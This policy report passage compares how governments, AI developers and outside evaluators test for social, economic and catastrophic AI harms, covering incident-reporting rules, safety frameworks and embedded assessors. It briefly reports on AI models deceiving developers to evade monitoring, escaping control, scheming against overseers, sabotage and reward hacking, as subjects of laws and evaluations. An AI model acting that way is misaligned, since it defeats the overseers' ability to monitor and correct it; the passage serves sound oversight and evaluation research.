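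China has also considered risks that develop over time. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of AI companions to assess how dependent their users had become. Few other governments had proposed measuring this.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Companies that use AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as hiring, lending and health care, must manage the risks and provide human oversight. Under the law, these companies need only try to assess the impact on people's rights, but public bodies should favour products that have had such an assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. That fine is small for a large company, so public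 purchasing may be the stronger incentive.

Several governments also test together. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members, and it ran the exercise that tested two models in ten languages. In December 2025, it adopted a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. The network can't make binding rules, but a shared method lets a small country use evidence that it couldn't afford to collect alone.

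### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Some laws also require companies to report harm after release. Under the EU's safety chapter, the reporting deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
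| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Companies must also update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The last row of the table matters most for social harms, because under it a developer might have to report systematic discrimination or a user's psychotic episode, even though neither is among the four risks it must assess before release.

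California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. California's definition includes catastrophic harm, injuries caused by a model that escapes control, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot that encourages one user to self-harm would usually not qualify.

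Most governments have nothing comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample doesn't represent all countries, and some governments may have arrangements they don't publicise.

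Reporting duties, like incident databases, miss slow harms. Qiao and colleagues say that effects on employment and education are accumulating gradually, and recommend sustained monitoring for such harms.

### The scope of two international reports

Lawmakers often rely on scientific reviews to decide which risks deserve a law. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They explain that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope complements the work of the UN's scientific panel. They kept chapters on the labour market and human autonomy, so the report still covers more than catastrophes.

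The UN panel's preliminary report has a wider scope and discusses sexual deepfakes, mental health, unequal safety between languages, and the dependence of many countries on foreign models and cloud services. Neither group tests AI systems or can require others to do so.

Dividing the work makes sense if governments read both reports. A minister who reads only the 2026 safety report could wrongly think that biased hiring tools had become a minor problem, because the researchers left that subject to others. The division also affects the kind of evidence governments receive. Frontier risks are suited to tests of the newest models, whereas many of the UN panel's topics require studies of users and populations, which take longer and cost more.

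### Which channels each regime covers

The table below compares the regimes across the ten channels of harm. "Required" means that under the regime, someone must test for the harm or show that safeguards against it work. "Voluntary" means that a public body runs or encourages such tests without compelling anyone. "Other law" means that a different law restricts the harm or makes someone responsible for it, whether or not that law requires a test. Risks that developers are only asked to consider under the EU's Code don't count as required.

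| Channel | EU AI Act | California and New York frontier laws | US federal framework | UK AI Security Institute | China's generative AI rules | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Required from December 2027 | Other law | Other law | Other law | Required | Voluntary |
| Abusive content | Required for sexual material | Other law | Other law | Voluntary | Required | Other law |
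| Privacy loss | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Required | Other law |
| Manipulation | Required for the largest models | Other law | Other law | Voluntary | Other law | Other law |
| Dependence and loss of skill | Other law | Other law | Absent | Voluntary | Other law | Absent |
| Bad advice | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Required for some services | Other law |
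| Job and wage loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fraud and cyber losses | Required for major cyber attacks | Required for catastrophes | Voluntary for cyber attacks | Voluntary | Other law | Other law |
| Financial instability | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law |
| Market power | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law | Other law |
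| Coverage | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

*Coverage* is the share of channels for which a regime requires or carries out tests, regardless of their quality. The British institute's voluntary study of persuasion may be more informative than a compulsory test that a developer designs for itself. The EU's coverage will be 3 of 10 channels until December 2027. Many entries cover only part of a channel. For dependence, for example, several laws protect users in crisis, but no regime requires anyone to measure whether people lose skills.

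### Do other laws already cover these harms?

The many "other law" entries are some evidence against the claim that governments neglect social and economic harms. An employer that discriminates breaks equality law whether a manager or a model rejected the applicant. Privacy, consumer and competition law also apply to AI, and a new AI statute could duplicate them.

Some of these laws require testing or something close to it. European trading firms must test their algorithms before using them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must assess every year how they affect elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being, and must pay for an independent audit. European privacy law requires an impact assessment before a company processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In California, employment regulations treat an employer's bias testing,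 or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

It also makes sense for frontier laws to concentrate on catastrophes, because testing is most valuable where compensation afterwards would fail. A court can order a company to compensate a rejected applicant, but compensation can't undo an epidemic, and a company that causes $50 billion of damage may go bankrupt before it pays.

The objection is much weaker when the victims don't know they have been harmed. A rejected applicant doesn't see the score that a white applicant with the same CV received. Laws that depend on complaints work badly in such cases unless someone else tests the system.

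Existing law also tends to focus on one company at a time, so a regulator could approve each fund's trading model or each seller's pricing agent and still miss the harm these systems cause together.

The gap is widest for jobs. Labour law regulates how employers dismiss people. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but a firm that only hires fewer graduates doesn't have to give any notice. None of the regimes in the table includes a duty to share usage or hiring data. Such a duty would be far less intrusive than a law against hiring fewer graduates, which would probably be a mistake because firms need to be able to change how they work.

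Governments regulate most of these harms but rarely require anyone to measure how much AI adds to them. They could close much of this gap without expanding the laws on catastrophic risk. For example, an equality body could run paired tests on popular hiring tools, and a central bank could stress-test the models that firms actually use. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers.

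## What developers and outside evaluators test, publish and act on

Where no law requires a test, the developer decides whether to run one. The largest developers have written some of these decisions into *safety frameworks*, company policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for. A framework usually sets *thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company plans to add stronger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. California, for example, can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for leaving a risk out of it.

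### Which risks have thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in December. A model or system reaches a threshold if it could do one of the following:

- Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
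- Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access.
- Do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for manipulation, discrimination, dependence, job losses or cyber attacks. Anthropic says the policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that the company's usage rules and research on societal impacts address other concerns. This research includes useful work, such as the index of how people use Claude in their jobs, but its results cannot trigger safeguards under the policy.

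OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion in an April 2025 revision, which its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents as a sharper focus on the most important risks.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework covers the four risks that the Code names, including harmful manipulation, which the company had dropped from a different document a year earlier. The company seems to have returned to the subject because of the law.

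Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI in September 2025 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale, so a chatbot that persuaded a few hundred pensioners to give up their savings would probably not reach it.

None of the three companies appears to have a threshold for economic harm. This is defensible, because a threshold requires a measurement that companies can make before release and a safeguard they can then apply, and they have neither for job losses.

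But a threshold could trigger a warning instead of a safeguard. For instance, a developer could warn labour ministries a month before release if a new model completed more than half of an occupation's tasks to a professional standard. An ordinary threshold, which triggers a safeguard, would suit dependence on AI. A company could give some volunteers a new version of its companion app and others the current version, and hold back the new version if its users saw their friends 10% less than the other group did.

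### More information, fewer promises

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

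In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes both, and favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It also points out that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more critical and urges Anthropic to reverse changes it made in this version. It also concludes that company frameworks in general have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

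Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic defines doubling the pace of AI progress as fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic said that its newest released model had probably not met it.

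Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but the difference could affect outsiders. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any risk report that covers a model past this threshold if the public version leaves out important information. If no current model counts, this rule may not apply yet. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one, but that review can be private.

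Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as more ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development, but not to a pause. The company promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

OpenAI changed its safety rules while assessing a model that the rules would cover. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of the framework didn't specify what the company would do about a model at the highest level, "Critical". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 a model called Astra had come close to that level for hacking and OpenAI was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical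 level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

Revising a safety rule after a serious incident is reasonable. But when a company writes the rule and applies it within the same few weeks, outsiders can't tell whether the rule guided the decision or was written to fit it.

### What developers publish about social harms

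*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies what companies report about social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and public rankings. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

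The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 to 3:

- 0: the report doesn't mention an evaluation.
- 1: it mentions the subject vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias.
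- 2: it gives a result, such as a benchmark score, but little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. A developer that described its bias tests in full, reported only a score for hate speech and ignored the other five subjects would average 5/7, or 0.71. Based on their quarterly scores, reports published at release averaged about 0.56, so the 0.77 average probably includes results that developers published later.

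Part of the gap comes from the design of the study. A release report scores zero on every subject it omits, whereas the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so these studies had something to report. They also included only peer-reviewed outside papers, which favours detailed ones. The comparison is good evidence that a buyer who wants to know about bias should look beyond the developer's own report, but it doesn't show that outsiders are three times as thorough when they study the same thing.

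Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8.06%) mentioned the working conditions of moderators and data labellers, and hardly any third-party work covered them. An outsider can test a chatbot for bias but can't find out how much a company pays its moderators in another country unless the company or the moderators disclose it.

Reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. Averaging the quarterly scores by year gives:

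| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reuel and colleagues also compared each company with its own past, which helps show whether the averages fell just because new developers with poor reporting entered the market. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned the subject only vaguely in its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Bias scores rose to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, but that quarter had only 11 models.

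Among the large American companies, Google had the highest average across all seven subjects, at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18, OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. Anthropic's reputation for caution about catastrophic risks is therefore a poor guide to how much it publishes about social risks. Models from government bodies averaged 0.36, lower than models from companies, universities or non-profits.

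### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

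Sensitive content gets more attention than bias or unequal performance. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputation and already treat toxic language as a business risk, while the other two problems seem less likely to embarrass them. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer can spread within hours, but a single screenshot can't show that a hiring tool passes 30% of one group and 18% of another.

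Some gaps have more innocent causes. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of staff and of good tests, and designing a new test takes a long time. These constraints plausibly explain the gaps on privacy and working conditions, where methods are poor, but not the drop in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, especially since few people outside Europe and North America agreed to take part. But the motives fit the pattern in the scores, and companies don't benefit when their staff admit to downplaying bias.

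### What the count leaves out

Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers disclosed about their tests, so a useless benchmark would score 3 if it was fully documented, and an excellent test would score 0 if the company disclosed nothing about it. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the study, though the team applied the same procedure to all of these.

The study also left out effects on people and society, such as lost trust or growing inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. Its labour category covers the people who help build AI, not those whose jobs AI might replace. The seven subjects therefore overlap with only a few of the ten channels of harm, mainly discrimination, abusive content and privacy. A developer could get full marks without studying dependence, bad advice, fraud or jobs.

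Reuel and colleagues chose subjects that developers can mostly assess before release, without knowing who will use the model. These should be the easiest social harms to report on, which makes the low scores more worrying.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators traditionally received a model shortly before its release and tested it from their own offices. In 2026, some of them began working inside the companies. That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

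OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms disappointed some observers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

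Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay can be reasonable, and is normal in computer security, where early publication could help criminals. It is harder to justify for most social harms. If an assessor finds that a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, publishing the result doesn't help anyone do harm, and parents could use it immediately.

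The embedded assessors examine few of the channels of harm. OpenAI's four look at alignment, safeguards and model monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, checking how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task properly). This is relevant to manipulation, but it covers the model's behaviour in tests rather than what happens to the people who talk to it.

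Testing before release has a similar focus. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyber attacks. The testers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also tested for risks from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, sabotage and deception. Of the ten channels, these tests cover some of manipulation and the hacking side of fraud and cyber losses. The announced topics don't include discrimination, bad advice, dependence or jobs.

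Some of these gaps matter less than they seem, because outsiders can test the public product for discrimination or bad advice. For other risks, the company holds the evidence. To study dependence, for example, an assessor would want to see how long people use a companion app, how often they return at night, and which design changes increased both figures. If an assessor had this data for six weeks, the public might learn more than it would from years of outside surveys.

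### An outsider's disagreement

METR's review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outsider with good access can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend was low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any harm.

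In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

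If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, each more capable model weakens the argument that it is low. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that the conclusion may not hold for later models.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement because they can't see the examples.

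No outsider has published a comparable review of a developer's claims about social harms, partly because the large developers make few such claims in a form that anyone could review. If a developer included a section on dependence in a risk report, it would have to state how many users are affected, how it knows, and what evidence would change its conclusions.

### Do the results change anything?

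A company's own test results sometimes change its decisions. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it required stronger safeguards, though it didn't cancel the release. Other precautions are harder to trace to a test. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. It isn't clear that any particular evaluation led to the pause.

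Outsiders' results seem to have less effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to them. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They then narrowed these down:

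1. 211 findings were bad news about an identifiable model or developer, and could involve a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
2. 179 findings also met the study's criteria for significant risk.
3. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public.

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. Companies often fix problems without announcing it, so the study can't show that they ignored 86% of the findings. If they had fixed half of the 154 findings without a counted response, the true response rate would be (25 + 77) / 179, or 57%, rather than 14%. Unannounced fixes could also reconcile the study with the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which reports that developers dealt with problems government institutes had found.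 Stephen Casper, the first author listed for the Harvard study, also contributed to that paper, which argues for more auditing.

Silent fixes are still unsatisfactory because a hospital that uses the model can't tell whether the fault is gone, and other developers don't learn how to fix it. A company could also announce a fix that doesn't work, so the researchers want someone to verify that fixes work.

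Governments did little more with the findings. The study found that 40 of the 211 were used in policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The study selected hazards using companies' safety frameworks, so it provides little evidence about how companies respond to findings on bias or dependence. They might respond to these more often, because the problems are usually cheaper to fix than a flaw that needs new security systems, or less often, because no framework requires them to act. Researchers could fairly easily do a similar count for social harms, starting with the 211 outside sources that Reuel and colleagues have collected.

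### Are the outside evaluators independent?

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have provided access and free use of their models. It lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a company. The other three had no company involvement, and all were of Chinese models that anyone could download. An evaluator that offends OpenAI or Anthropic might lose access to models that it can't get anywhere else.

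Companies can also control what evaluators disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies might have refused to take part without this condition, but it means the public report may leave out relevant facts.

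METR's review of Anthropic's report is good evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because it shows that an evaluator can publicly contradict the developer that gave it privileged access. But one critical review doesn't show that evaluators are always so frank, and there is no record of the tests that evaluators don't propose for fear of losing access.

Personal ties are another concern, since the field is small and people move between evaluators and developers. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who have relatives, partners or housemates there. Anthropic also avoids teams whose success depends entirely on working with AI companies. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic still chooses its own reviewers, subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. OpenAI's arrangement includes disclosure of conflicts of interest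 and "cool off" periods.

Independent evaluators also need skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that early evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. An evaluator who still does this may miss what a model can do with tools and several hours to work. A developer could also use this criticism to dismiss inconvenient results, so evaluators should publish enough about their method for others to judge it.

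Testing for social harms requires skills that experts in detecting sabotage may not have, such as recruiting lonely pensioners for a trial or adjusting payroll data for interest rates. Companies that want to know about these harms would have to involve psychologists, labour economists and people rejected by hiring tools, most of whom have no connection to the AI industry.

### Proposed remedies

*Accreditation* would let a public body or professional association check evaluators' skill and conflicts of interest before their assessments count for legal purposes. It would help buyers who can't judge an evaluator themselves. But if the rules suited only large firms, they could exclude the university researchers who have done much of the detailed work on bias. A better scheme would accredit people for particular methods, such as paired tests or clinical trials, and leave everyone free to publish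 without accreditation.

Legal protection for researchers, often called a *safe harbour*, would stop companies from suing them or closing their accounts for testing a product in good faith. It would cost governments very little and would help most with harms that outsiders can find through the public product, such as discrimination and bad advice. It wouldn't give researchers access to training data or usage records.

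Reuel and colleagues suggest protecting developers too, so that they have less to fear from reporting honestly. Such protection needs limits. A company that discloses a biased hiring tool might deserve a lower fine, but the applicants it rejected should still be able to claim compensation.

Public funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on companies and pay for studies that no company wants to run. Some of these studies would be cheap by government standards. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness, paying every participant $100 would have cost about $98,000, plus the researchers' time. But a government that funds evaluations may not want to publish bad results about a domestic company or about its own chatbot.

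Mandatory access would matter most for evidence that only companies hold. Legislators have mostly debated compulsory audits for catastrophic risks, and these audits need access to a model's internal workings. For social harms, totals from usage data and the results of companies' own product experiments would often be more useful than that access. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

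Access won't help if nobody acts on the results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone doesn't make results useful. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

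A simple version would give a developer 60 days to respond publicly to a serious finding. The developer could report a fix, commit to one by a certain date, or explain why it thinks the evaluator is wrong. The evaluator could then repeat the test. The United States has a similar rule for transport safety. When accident investigators send a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it.
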